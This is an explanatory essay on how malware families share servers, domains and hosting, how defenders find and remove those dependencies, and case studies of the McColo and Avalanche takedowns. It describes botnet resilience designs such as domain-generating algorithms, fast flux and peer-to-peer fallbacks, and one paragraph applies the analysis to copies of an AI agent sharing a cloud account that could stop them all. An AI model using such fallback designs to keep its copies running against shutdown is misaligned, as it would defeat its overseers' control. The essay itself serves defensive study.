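# Shared infrastructure and the joint takedown of malware families, with lessons for copies of an AI agent

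## What malware families share and inherit

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, send spam, encrypt files for ransom or let strangers use the machine. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code and that analysts recognise under one name, such as Emotet or Qakbot. Most of these programs are worth little to a criminal without servers that issue instructions, domain names that lead to those servers, companies that rent out machines, and some way of getting paid. A takedown is an organised action, often by police and technology companies together, that cuts malware off from infrastructure it needs. A shared dependency is a server, company or account that several copies or families need in order to work. Removing it can cause a correlated takedown, in which they all stop working together.

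### A bot and its settings

A bot is an infected computer under remote control, and a botnet is a group of bots that one controller runs through a command server. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists data theft, financial fraud, ransomware, spam and floods of junk traffic among the uses of botnets. Operators can also rent their bots to other criminals who want malware installed, a trade called pay-per-install.

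An invented family, Heron, illustrates the mechanics. An office worker opens an email attachment, and a small program inside it downloads Heron and starts it. Heron's file contains the addresses of three command servers, A, B and C, and a cryptographic key for checking the operator's signature. Heron contacts A, then B if A does not respond, and then C. Whichever server responds gives the new bot an identity number and some work, such as a list of email addresses and the text of a spam message. The bot reports its results at intervals, and each time the server can send back more work, a newer version of Heron or a new list of server addresses. The bot checks the signature on each message before acting on it. Only the operator has the separate key needed to sign messages, so someone who takes over just address A can see the bots connect but cannot give them orders.

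Real botnets follow much the same cycle, though they differ in details such as whether they check signatures. In *Master of Puppets*, Saito and Stringhini (2015) worked from the source code of the command server for Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012. Cutwail arrived through Pushdo, a loader, which is malware used mainly to install other malware. A new bot reported an identity number of zero, and the server assigned it a real one. The bot then received spam templates and parts of an address list, and sent back delivery statistics. Qakbot's command server can likewise update the bot and send it new addresses, according to an analysis by the security company Elastic.

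Suppose Heron's operator infects 10,000 computers with the same file, so every copy has A, B and C in its settings. If defenders remove only A, the bots switch to B. If they remove A and B, the operator can still use C to send every bot three replacement addresses. But if they remove all three before the operator can do that, all 10,000 bots lose contact at once, even though nobody has touched the infected computers. If each copy had its own server, removing three servers would disconnect only three bots.

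The addresses and the key are inherited infrastructure, meaning what a new copy receives from the operator or copy that made it. In real malware, tens of thousands of outwardly different files can rely on a few hundred addresses. Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Emotets*, extracted the settings from about 24,000 Emotet program files, mostly from the first half of 2022. Each file listed between 20 and 63 server addresses, but the whole collection contained only 328 different addresses, arranged in 89 distinct lists, and two pairs of keys. These are counts of files, so they don't show how many infected computers relied on each list.

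### Two kinds of coupling

Heron's copies can be stopped together because they carry the same settings. Separate families can also be stopped together if they buy from the same supplier. A hypothetical second family, Plover, has its own code, operator and command servers, but those servers are in the same rented data centre as Heron's. The two families' settings have no addresses in common, so seizing Heron's three servers leaves Plover untouched. Closing the hosting company, however, stops both families, at least until their operators find new hosting and a way to direct their bots to it.

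Analysts have found many cases of malware families sharing hosting infrastructure. HP's *Mapping Out a Malware Distribution Network* describes a set of web servers in the United States that distributed ten major malware families between May 2018 and March 2019, including five banking trojans and two ransomware families. HP's analysts inferred that one party ran the email and hosting while others ran the malware. In *C2Store*, a dataset of command servers, Jain, Alam and colleagues (2023) identified 250 internet addresses that each hosted more than five command servers for different botnet families at the same time. *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication*, by Lever, Kotzias and colleagues, examined the network traffic of 26.8 million malware samples from 2011 to 2015 and found that one small block of addresses at a Portuguese hosting company served domains of four families (Sality, Wapomi,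 Ramnit and Techsnab). This is weaker evidence of sharing than that of Jain and colleagues, since addresses in the same block may belong to different machines, but the difference hardly matters for a takedown aimed at the hosting company.

It is tempting to read all of this off the family name, and that is a mistake. A family name is a fact about code. It does not settle who runs the malware or which servers it needs, and these come apart in practice:

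- Copies can share code and probably an operator, yet no servers. The security company Trend Micro collected 571 Emotet programs in the summer of 2018 and sorted them by key and server list. Trend Micro's *Examining Emotet’s Activities, Infrastructure* describes two groups with no command server in common, although someone had compiled programs for both within about three minutes of each other on the same evening. The two groups also delivered much the same malware to their victims. Trend Micro's reading is that the split was there to make tracking harder and to reduce the chance of losing everything.
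- Copies can share code but neither servers nor an operator. Zeus, a banking trojan, was for sale as a kit, so that, as Ife and colleagues point out, separate Zeus campaigns may belong to independent criminals. Taking the servers of one does nothing to the next.
- HP's ten families shared servers while differing in code and, apparently, in who operated them.

Anyone planning a takedown therefore needs to know which servers and services a given set of copies depends on, and the family name is only a starting point for finding out. Even Emotet's separation was not always complete. By 2022 the botnet again consisted of two parts with different keys, and Boyarchuk and colleagues found only one address that both used. It appeared in well over half of all the files. They could not explain the overlap, but suggested that the operators may have added the address to both parts by accident.

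### The layers, and who can revoke them

Malware families share resources at several layers, and a different party can shut off each one. Revocation means that whoever controls an account, credential, server or payment service withdraws it.

| Layer | What copies or families share | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Command servers | Machines that issue instructions and updates | The company renting out the machine; its rightful owner, if criminals broke into it; police with a seizure order |
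| Domain names | Names that lead bots to the servers | The registrar that sold the name, or the registry in charge of its ending, such as .com |
| Hosting | A company or network that houses many servers | The data centres and internet providers that supply it |
| Relay networks | Machines that pass traffic along and hide the real servers | Each machine's owner or internet provider; police, if they reach the servers that control the relays |
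| Loaders | A supply of already infected computers | The loader's operator, or whoever takes over its command servers |
| Payment | Banks, card processors, currency exchanges | Those same institutions |

The company that can shut down a malware family's servers may not want to. Bulletproof hosts are companies that rent out servers and ignore complaints about criminal customers, so the providers that connect them to the rest of the internet have to cut them off instead, which is difficult. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, warns that these hosts increasingly resell machines leased or stolen from legitimate providers, who may not know. An internet provider that blocks the whole network then cuts off innocent customers too. A bulletproof host can also get a new network number within two to five business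 days and move its addresses there.

A malware family that relies on few addresses may still rely on many networks. Emotet's 328 addresses were few compared with 24,000 files, but they were spread across 144 networks, most of which held just one address. Boyarchuk and colleagues think most of the machines were hacked web servers that relayed traffic to the actual command servers. Taking down the relays would have meant persuading well over a hundred network operators to act at about the same time, so the command servers were the better target for anyone who could find them.

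Removing each layer also has a different effect. Without command servers, bots sit idle on infected machines. Removing a loader prevents new infections through that route but leaves existing ones running, since the malware it delivered has its own command servers. Upatre, for example, was a loader that installed the banking trojan Dyre, and Ife and colleagues note that it had also delivered GameOver Zeus, Locky and Dridex. Removing Upatre would have stopped it from delivering any of these, but their existing bots would have stayed connected. Cutting off payment leaves all connections intact but removes the reason for running the botnet. Saito and Stringhini report that researchers regard payment as one of the weak links because the money often has to pass through legitimate institutions.

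### Sinkholes, and the designs meant to resist takedowns

Defenders often prefer to redirect a botnet's traffic rather than switch its servers off. They send the traffic from infected computers to a sinkhole, which is a server they run themselves. If Heron's settings contained domain names instead of numerical addresses, the registry could point those names at a sinkhole, and every Heron bot would connect to it. The operator would lose contact with the bots, and the defenders would get a list of infected machines whose owners they could warn, though the malware would still be on those machines.

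Malware can keep contacting domain names long after its operator has lost control of them. NASK, the Polish organisation that manages domain names ending in .pl, has run a sinkhole for the Polish domains of the Virut botnet since 2014. Lever and colleagues found that more than a million Virut samples run on analysts' test machines in 2015 contacted it. Sinkholes can also mislead anyone looking for shared dependencies, because one that receives traffic from several families looks very much like a server that criminals share on a map of addresses.

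Operators have responded to takedowns with three main design changes. Each removes an obvious point of failure but leaves something else shared.

**Domain-generating algorithms** address the weakness of fixed names. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) explains that a blocklist of known command domains is static because someone has to discover a domain before adding it. Operators therefore began to give malware a rule for generating many random-looking names, perhaps a thousand a day computed from the date. The operator registers one or a few of them, and the bots try the names until one works. This favours the operator, who needs only one name, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Of the more than 110,000 names that the Necurs family produced in the data of Lever and colleagues, just one was active. Across all families, at least 44 percent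 of the domains that malware looked up came from such algorithms, and fewer than 2 percent of those resolved to an address.

Every copy inherits the same rule for generating domain names. An analyst who recovers the rule from one copy can work out next month's names today, and registries can then block them or direct them to a sinkhole before the operator registers them. In *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) rebuilt the algorithms of 43 families and variants and checked the registration status of more than 18 million names. They note that early malware used generated names only as a fallback channel, for when a copy could no longer reach its controller the first way. Several later botnets used them as the main channel.

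**Fast flux** protects the servers behind a domain name by frequently changing the IP address the name leads to. The address typically changes every three to five minutes, according to *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, so by the time a defender has blocked one it is already out of use. The addresses usually belong to infected computers that act as relays. In a variant called double flux, the name servers, which translate the domain into an address, also change frequently. Some bulletproof hosts sell fast flux as a service, so unrelated malware families can share it too. The domain name stays the same, and a registrar or registry can still withdraw it.

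**Peer-to-peer control** goes furthest, because it needs no central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes commands to them, so removing any one machine doesn't cut off the rest. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared twelve variants of such botnets in *SoK* and found several of them much harder to disrupt than centralised ones. Many still used central servers for tasks such as collecting stolen data, but shutting these down usually achieved little, since the operator could direct the bots to new servers through the peer network.

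Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet must accept peers they can't verify, because a central authority that vouched for each peer would bring back the single point of failure. Defenders can therefore join the network and feed false entries into the bots' peer lists until the bots communicate only with a sinkhole. Researchers disabled the first two versions of the Kelihos botnet this way, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third version was still running late in 2012. Shared code does create a shared dependency in a peer-to-peer botnet, since the copies need no common server but a flaw in their common protocol exposes all of them. Exploiting that flaw may not disable a botnet permanently. Rossow and colleagues found that several botnets could recover from an initially successful attack through a fallback channel.

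The same question arises for AI agents that can start copies of themselves. An AI copy is one running instance of an agent, together with the model, instructions, memory and resources that came with it. If copies share a cloud account or credentials, whoever controls the account may be able to stop them all at once. How far this holds depends on what the copies share and how quickly any of them could replace it.

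## Finding shared dependencies and estimating what one shutdown would stop

Removing a shared dependency does little good unless defenders have found all of it, and they usually start with only a few domain names that malware has been seen contacting. From these they have to work out what else the botnet uses, how much of the botnet would lose contact if they acted, and how many innocent websites they would also knock out.

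In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues complained that takedowns were still mostly improvised, and built a system called rza to make them methodical. It can recommend domains for a future takedown or check what a past one missed.

### From one known domain to the rest

The method relies on passive DNS, a log of which domain names led to which internet addresses on which days. rza used a log of lookups by customers of a large North American internet provider. Domain names are cheaper than servers, so an operator who loses a name tends to point a new one at the same machine. Anyone studying the malware on a given day sees only the name then in use, but the log records that both names led to the same address.

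Suppose a later version of Heron finds its servers by domain name, and defenders know one name, H1. The search then goes like this:

1. **Addresses.** rza lists every address that H1 led to in the previous seven days. It throws out known sinkholes, addresses where companies park unused domains, and private addresses that lead nowhere on the public internet. Operators often point idle domains at private addresses, which would make unrelated botnets look connected.
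2. **Other domains at those addresses.** The log shows that H2, a Plover domain called P1 and a bakery's website all led to the same machine. rza removes any name belonging to the 10,000 most popular websites, but the bakery is not among them.
3. **Malware and reputation.** A database of malware that analysts have run in laboratories shows Heron programs contacting H2 and Plover programs contacting P1. Nothing contacts the bakery. A separate system scores each domain's reputation from 0 to 1, and rza counts anything above 0.5 as malicious.
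4. **Tests of what the malware does when its servers vanish.** rza runs each Heron program five times. One run is undisturbed. In two runs, a short one and one twice as long, every lookup outside a list of popular sites returns the message that the domain does not exist. In the last two, again short and long, rza breaks off the program's connections instead.

Comparing the runs shows whether a program has a fallback channel and what kind it is. A program that contacts the same places every time has no fallback. If it contacts more places when disturbed, but no more in the longer run than in the shorter one, it has a fixed list of spares. A program that keeps finding new places throughout the run is generating domain names or searching for peers. Nadji and colleagues tuned these rules on 595 programs from ten families whose fallback behaviour they already knew, and the rules classified 97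 percent of those programs correctly.

With H1 and H2 unavailable, Heron tries H3. The defenders run all three names through the process again from the start and find nothing further, which gives them their list. If Heron had fallen back on generated names or a peer network, seizing a fixed list would not have been enough. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day, and a working group registered all of them in advance.

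P1 shows that Heron and Plover share a server, which neither family's own settings would have revealed. That makes it interesting to anyone looking beyond a single family, although it is a stray result when rza is used as designed, on one botnet at a time.

People still have to decide how much to remove. They can remove every linked domain and every domain the tests found, which Nadji and colleagues call the "nuclear" option. Or they can remove only the linked domains with bad reputations, along with those the tests found.

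### Two measures of a takedown

To judge a past takedown, rza compares the traffic to the domains that defenders targeted with the traffic to the domains it would have suggested. Let M(D) be the median number of successful lookups per day for a set of domains D. Then

takedown improvement ratio = M(D1) / M(D2)

risk = M(D1) − M(D2)

where D2 is the set that the takedown targeted and D1 is one of rza's sets. If the defenders took only H1, with 1,000 lookups a day, while H1, H2 and H3 together received 4,000, the ratio is 4 and the takedown left three quarters of the traffic alone. A ratio of 1 or less means that the takedown already covered as much traffic as rza's set. The risk is 3,000 lookups a day, the most that could go astray if H2 and H3 turned out to be innocent.

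Both measures come from the same two medians, so neither distinguishes a missed command server from an innocent website. Adding a popular innocent website to D1 raises both the apparent improvement and the risk. The usefulness of both measures therefore depends on which set goes into D1.

### Kelihos, Zeus and 3322.org

Nadji and colleagues examined operations against Kelihos in September 2011, a Zeus botnet in March 2012, and the domain 3322.org in September 2012. Microsoft had obtained court orders for all three.

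| rza's set, compared with the domains taken | Kelihos | Zeus | 3322.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio: all linked domains | 10.23 | 14.32 | 654.94 |
| Ratio: linked domains with a bad reputation | 5.69 | 3.92 | 18.96 |
| Ratio: linked domains that known malware contacts | 0.91 | 0.98 | 13.82 |
| Ratio: domains from the laboratory tests | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Risk: all linked domains, lookups a day | 42,416 | 7,486,221 | 20,890,774 |

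**Kelihos** was a spam botnet that sent about four billion messages a day. Lookups of the targeted domains stopped on the day of the takedown, and the few malware domains that the order had missed went quiet within days. Nadji and colleagues call the operation largely a success. A spike in bad-reputation traffic came from one malicious domain that used Kelihos's servers but that they could not tie to Kelihos itself, so the ratio of 5.69 for that traffic need not contradict their judgment. The domain may have been another P1. A more serious gap was the peer-to-peer fallback found in tests of 168 Kelihos programs. New variants emerged soon after the takedown, and Nadji and colleagues think the fallback may have helped.

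None of the 2,825 Zeus programs tested had such a fallback. Microsoft evidently sinkholed more domains than the court order listed, because its sinkhole received far more traffic than the listed domains could account for, and some of that traffic arrived before the date in the order. The domains with bad reputations still had 2.2 times as much traffic as this larger set. Another group of defenders was already running a sinkhole for part of the same botnet, and that sinkhole lost some of its traffic when Microsoft acted.

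**3322.org** offered subdomains to the public, and the Nitol botnet used some of them. To help Microsoft stop the botnet, a court gave it control of the whole domain's name server. Microsoft sent the subdomains it judged malicious to a sinkhole. The sinkholed subdomains received about 32,000 lookups a day, an estimate based on the ratio and risk together. Related domains that known malware contacted received nearly fourteen times as many. The operation covered only names ending in .3322.org, though the same servers also hosted malicious domains with other endings. The names that Microsoft did not sinkhole, very probably including malicious ones, got professional name service from then on. None of the 10,135 programs that Nadji and colleagues tested could generate domain names or use peers, so sinkholing a fuller list of domains might have disabled much of the malware.

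The Zeus and 3322.org results also show why the broad list needs checking before anyone uses it. Only 3 percent of the linked domains in the Zeus case, and 6 percent in the 3322.org case, belonged to the set that rza classed as truly malicious. Even that set is a stand-in made up of rza's own bad-reputation domains and test results, because no independent list of a botnet's domains exists for comparison.

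The choice of log also affects the result. When Nadji and colleagues repeated the Zeus analysis with a passive DNS database that other researchers could use, the bad-reputation ratio was 1.01 instead of 3.92. They describe the two sets of results as largely consistent and attribute the differences to region. That seems generous, because a planner would conclude from the first log that most of the malicious traffic had escaped the takedown, and from the second that the takedown had caught nearly all of it.

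### Forty-two of forty-five

In April 2013 Nadji and colleagues ran rza on 45 botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking, and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. They describe the 42 as having no contingency plan for the loss of their central servers, but in their detailed results only 25 had no fallback. The other 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, which defenders can seize along with the main ones. Of the remaining three botnets, two generated domain names and one used a peer-to-peer network.

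This result fits the general point that criminals build only as much resilience as they have to. But it is limited to botnets that Damballa already knew by their domains. Emotet's settings, for instance, listed IP addresses, so taking down domain names would not have affected them. In a short laboratory run, a program that waits a month before trying its fallback would also appear to have none. And someone still has to withdraw the domains and keep them withdrawn. After defenders seized the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, its operators bribed a registrar to return them.

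Taking down some of the 42 could also cause much more collateral damage than taking down others. Laboratory tests of one botnet found domains that received about 217 million more lookups a day than its known command domains. That excess is forty times the excess for all its linked domains. That much traffic suggests that the malware had contacted a popular legitimate service, perhaps to check that the computer was online. Even the narrower of rza's two options includes the domains from the tests, so a person would have to notice any legitimate ones before anyone sent a request to a registrar.

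Lookups are a rough proxy for people. A bot that retries its server every minute produces 1,440 lookups a day, while one that checks in each morning produces one. Networks also store recent answers and hide many computers behind one address. According to Ife and colleagues, *Still Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis, 2017) added counts of the botnet's population to the risk formula four years later, examined two more takedowns and discussed policy at greater length. With a population count, a planner no longer has to assume that twice as many lookups means twice as many infected computers.

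### Starting from the hosting

rza begins with one botnet and works outwards. A search for dependencies that serve many families can begin with the hosting instead, as Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Connected Colors*, did. For eight months from May 2011 they collected malicious domains and addresses from spam, blacklists and malware laboratories, and drew a map. Each point was a block of 256 neighbouring addresses, and a line joined two blocks if the same domain had pointed into both.

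The map had 64,030 blocks. A little over half had no connections, and a clustering algorithm sorted the rest into 4,504 groups, which Nadji and colleagues treat as separate criminal networks. In about 87 percent of the groups, every block was connected to every other. More than half of these fully connected groups were small enough that cancelling as few as five domain names would have disabled each one.

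Large networks needed some order of attack. *Connected Colors* ranks each block by multiplying three quantities: its malicious addresses, the malicious domains that had pointed into it, and its eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for a block with many neighbours or with important ones. Nadji and colleagues then simulated removing blocks from the top of the ranking down, and counted the lookups that would fail:

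- In the network that had hosted the Rustock spam botnet, removing 20 percent of the blocks stopped 70 percent of the lookups, because much of the malicious hosting sat in a dense core.
- In a network around the Russian host Masterhost, which had no such core, the worst 20 percent accounted for 40 percent of lookups.
- In a network of infected computers that provided fast flux, it took 40 percent of the blocks to stop 80 percent of the lookups.
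- The hardest case was MojoHost, a legitimate company whose servers seven criminal operations were abusing. Their other hosting was spread over 58 networks, and no small group of blocks carried most of the traffic.

These estimates cover only the immediate loss and assume that no operator responds. They are also distorted because the map mixes malicious networks with others. The most central networks in the Rustock cluster included companies that park unused domains, and Cloudflare, which was running sinkholes for Kelihos. A planner who relied on the ranking alone might have shut down other defenders first.

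Defenders took down Rustock in March 2011, two months before the data begin, but the hosting it depended on stayed up. During the following eight months, other criminals brought an average of 4,381 new malicious domains a day to that hosting.

### The arithmetic of shared loss

A map of this kind shows who would lose service, but a planner may also want to know how likely a whole group is to end. Take n families that depend on one hosting company. Let s be the chance that defenders remove the company within a year. Let q be the chance that a given family ends that year for reasons of its own, such as an arrest, if the company survives. For now, assume that losing the company ends every family for good. Then

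chance that a given family ends = s + (1 − s)q

chance that all n end = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

The second formula has two parts because all n families can end in two ways. Either the company shuts down, or it stays up and each family happens to end separately.

The correlation between two families' losses follows from the same reasoning. Both end with probability s + (1 − s)q². Subtracting the square of the single-family chance leaves a covariance of s(1 − s)(1 − q)². Dividing this by the variance of a single family's outcome gives

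correlation = s(1 − q) / (s + (1 − s)q)

With 20 families, s = 0.3 and q = 0.1, each family has a 37 percent chance of ending, and the correlation is 0.73. The chance that all 20 end is about 30 percent, almost entirely because the company might be removed. If the families were independent, with the same 37 percent chance each, the chance of losing all 20 would be 0.37^20, or about 2 in a billion.

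On average, 7.4 families end whether or not they share a host, but sharing one makes the extremes far more likely, including the worst outcome for defenders, in which no family ends. The chance of that outcome is about 8.5 percent with the shared host and roughly 1 in 10,000 without it.

Safety engineers call this structure common-cause failure. A power station with three backup pumps has much less protection than it seems to if one cable supplies all three. The **beta-factor model**, a standard tool in the field, splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a fraction β that comes from a cause affecting all components at once. The 20 families fit this model exactly. Converted to rates over the year, s and q give a β of about 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the risk to each family comes from the shared host. Engineers usually work with values of 0.1 or less because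 they take care to keep their backups separate.

Real malware families usually form overlapping groups, some sharing a host, some a loader and some a payment processor. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more general model in 1967, in which a separate shock can strike any subset of components, and a component lasts until the first shock that hits it. This model fits better but requires far too much information, because 20 families have more than a million possible subsets. In practice an analyst would keep only the few shocks that correspond to known dependencies.

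Even one extra dependency changes the result considerably. If ten of the 20 families move to a second host, and defenders have an independent 30 percent chance of removing each host, each family's risk is still 37 percent, but the chance that all 20 end drops from 30 percent to 9 percent. If a single operation removes either both hosts or neither, that chance returns to 30 percent. This supports coordinating takedowns, provided that preparing the larger operation does not lower s.

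### Monocultures

The best-known version of this argument in computer security was about the victims. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that Microsoft's dominance had made most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same attack at the same time. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that redundancy works well against random faults, because a spare computer can take over from a broken one, but has little value against an attack that reaches every machine with the same flaw. The defence against such an attack is diversity, with different machines running different software.

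Criminals have the same weakness when their bots share a command server, however many bots there are. The mechanism differs slightly, because the Nimda and Slammer worms that Geer and colleagues give as examples spread from one vulnerable machine to the next, while a seizure happens once, at the central server.

The report had a mixed reception, partly because it was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case. The journalist Jon Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003), agreed that a Windows monoculture was a global security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory". *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) bases its case on ecology, where the richest ecosystems are the most diverse. The magazine printed it as a debate with Dave Aucsmith, and they disagreed partly over whether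 software monocultures exist.

That objection is a serious one, because two Windows computers can differ in version, settings and installed fixes, so a flaw in one may be absent from the other. Diversity can also come from inside a single product. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code so that copies differed from one another, and Geer, who had lost a job over the 2003 report, spoke of "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The report's critics could equally have said that Vista supported their view, since Microsoft was adding diversity while its market share stayed the same.

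Planning a takedown requires finding which layer is the same across a malware family's files. Emotet's files vary, which helps them evade antivirus software but doesn't protect them if they lose the addresses they share.

### What a fallback channel changes

Even a little diversity makes a total loss much less likely. In the earlier example of 20 families on one host, assume that each family independently has a 10 percent chance of having a working fallback channel. When defenders remove the host, a family ends if it has no working fallback (90 percent) or if it has one but ends for an unrelated reason (10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent), which gives a total of 91 percent. The chance that all 20 end after a removal is 0.91^20, or about 15 percent. Since the removal itself has a 30 percent chance of happening, the overall chance of losing all 20 is about 4.5 percent.

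| Chance that a family's fallback works | Average share of families that a removal ends | Chance that a removal ends all 20 | Chance that all 20 end, with s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% | 25% |
| 10% | 91% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 73% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

With a 10 percent fallback chance, the correlation between two families' losses falls only from 0.73 to 0.61, while the chance of total loss falls by a factor of more than six. Anyone who reports only the correlation or the average share can miss this drop entirely. The effect grows with the number of families. With 100 families and the same fallback chance, the chance of total loss is about 1 in 40,000.

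This calculation's weak point is that it assumes fallbacks work or fail independently. If all 20 families rent the same backup host, and it has a 10 percent chance of working, a removal still ends 91 percent of families on average. But the fallback now fails for all 20 families at once, and the chance of total loss is 27 percent. Tests like rza's are therefore worth running on several families side by side, to see whether their fallbacks rely on the same infrastructure.

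### Suppression and elimination

The table covers two aims that people often conflate. The average share measures suppression, which means reducing the number of families or bots at work, perhaps only for a time. The chance of total loss measures elimination, which means leaving none able to resume. Improving one may do little for the other.

Suppose the defenders in the last example can either double the chance of removing the host, from 30 to 60 percent, or find and disable half of the fallbacks beforehand, cutting the chance that any given fallback works from 10 to 5 percent. The first plan is clearly better for suppression, since it raises each family's risk of ending from 34 to 59 percent, while the second raises it only to 36. But if the goal is elimination, the second plan is better. It raises the chance that all 20 families end from 4.5 percent to about 12, compared with about 9 under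 the first.

Disrupting malware is often worthwhile even if the effect is temporary. Spam fell by about two thirds when the hosting company McColo lost its connections in 2008, and the messages this stopped were never sent, even though the botnets later found other hosts. A single surviving family is a bigger problem if it can infect new computers or sell access to infected ones to the operators who lost theirs.

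The formulas also overstate what a shutdown achieves because they treat every ending as permanent. *Assessing the Aftermath* studied a police operation that began in December 2022 against DDoS-for-hire websites, which sell floods of junk traffic. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, in a median of one day. Latrodectus, a malware family, resurfaced in the second half of 2025 after law enforcement had targeted it, and Spamhaus, which tracks botnet servers, recalled an old saying that takedowns without arrests only produce smarter criminals. Kelihos, whose domains went dead promptly in September 2011, was still one of the most active spam botnets more than five years later. It combined its peer network with backup domains until April 2017, when the US Department of Justice announced another takedown and, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet*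 (2017), the arrest of its suspected operator.

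## Shutting down hosts and networks that serve many families

Since 2008, companies and police have shut down several services that carried many malware families at once. They include a hosting company, a platform that supplied relays and domain names, two networks of hijacked home devices, and a series of bulletproof hosts. These cases test the assumption behind the calculation of shared losses, that a family is finished when its host disappears.

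### McColo

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California, but was controlled from Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Its customers included fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse, and the operators of six major botnets, who kept their command servers there. Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for years without result. McColo could ignore complaints because it ran the machines, but it relied on Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric to connect them to the internet. Both companies dropped McColo after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

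McColo went offline late on 11 November 2008. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reports that the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 bots trying and failing to reach their command servers. Another security company, Marshal8e6, found that three of the botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, had been sending nearly 70 percent of the world's spam. It then measured a 70 percent fall in spam, as expected if all three had stopped almost completely.

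Other reported drops in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60 percent. It thought the low figures probably came from mail systems that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists, which are lists of addresses known to send spam. Blocklists already stopped most botnet spam, so these systems had never counted most of the mail that disappeared.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, provides data that fit this explanation. They come from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and cover seven weeks around the shutdown. Ordinary mail stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped and also varied much less from day to day, as if a few very large senders had gone. The filters did not all see the same drop:

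- Spam from blocklisted addresses fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. This comparison is the weakest, since it covers only a few customers and half a month.
- Messages to people who did not exist had reached 900,000 on some days. They fell to about 50,000.

Both filters had evidently caught mostly botnet mail, so they became less useful once the botnets stopped sending. A provider that relied on them would have noticed a smaller improvement than one that filtered messages by content. The figures of 5 and 90 percent could therefore both be accurate for the same event.

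The providers had cut McColo's connections but left its servers intact. On Saturday 15 November, McColo bought a new connection through a reseller, which linked it to a San Jose node of the European network Telia. Bots controlled from its servers began sending spam again. One careless supplier had undone the takedown for the hours it took Telia to cancel the connection.

Investigators told Spamhaus that many of the command servers at McColo had moved there from Atrivo, another American host that had lost its connections weeks earlier. By the time Spamhaus wrote about McColo, some of these servers were moving again, to Russia.

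### How the McColo botnets came back

Srizbi's bots used a domain-generating algorithm as their fallback channel. FireEye worked out the algorithm and began registering the names before the criminals could. The names changed every three days, and after registering a couple of hundred, FireEye decided it could not afford to continue, according to a news report that the Infowarrior mailing list reposted as *Massive botnet returns from the dead*.

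Srizbi's operators then registered domain names in Russia and pointed them at new command servers, most of them in Estonia. According to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), some 100,000 infected machines were able to connect for about 13 hours, though many were probably switched off. The operators sent spam templates aimed at Russian speakers, most likely as a test. The Estonian servers went offline before the operators could do much more, leaving one server in Frankfurt that researchers were still trying to shut down.

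A botnet that had sent an estimated 40 percent of the world's spam thus nearly recovered in full because a private company ran out of money for domain names. Registries can block such names without buying them, as they did on a large scale in the later Avalanche case.

Rustock had already reconnected the week before Srizbi did, and spam was rising again. Rustock kept running until defenders took it down separately in 2011. Mega-D also needed a separate operation. Computerwoche describes how FireEye got Mega-D's American command servers shut down but had no success with providers overseas. Domain registrars then disabled the domain names that led to the command servers, and FireEye registered the spare names listed in the bots' code, so the operators could no longer use the servers still running abroad. Closing McColo stopped three of the world's largest spam botnets on the same day, but at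 least two of them survived.

### Avalanche

The Avalanche operation of 2016 was also designed to close off the routes back. Avalanche registered domain names and rented them to criminals, along with a layered network of relays through which the criminals controlled their bots and collected stolen data. It protected the relays with double flux, the more elaborate form of fast flux. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues count 21 malware families that used Avalanche in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (2020). The 20 listed in Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) include the banking trojans Citadel and Vawtrak, the ransomware TeslaCrypt and the loader Smoke Loader.

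No single company could have shut all this down. The servers were in many countries, and the malware generated domain names under more than 60 endings, each managed by a registry. If even one registry had failed to act, the operators could have regained control of their bots.

German police began investigating Avalanche in 2012, after a wave of ransomware. They did not seek broad international help until 2015, according to *Operation Avalanche* (2017), an account by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Planners first intended to act that year, but postponed the operation to late 2016 to identify the people behind Avalanche. Some governments worried about sovereignty because the servers were in several jurisdictions. Some countries' laws also seemed not to allow seizing domain names that nobody had registered yet, but a Eurojust expert pointed out that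 the names would exist by the time anyone acted. Meanwhile, analysts worked through more than 130 terabytes of captured data to map the servers.

During the delay, Avalanche was sending more than a million harmful emails a week, according to INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016). A year's delay at that rate meant more than 50 million emails. But waiting allowed investigators to make five arrests, whereas the people who shut down McColo had not tried to arrest anyone.

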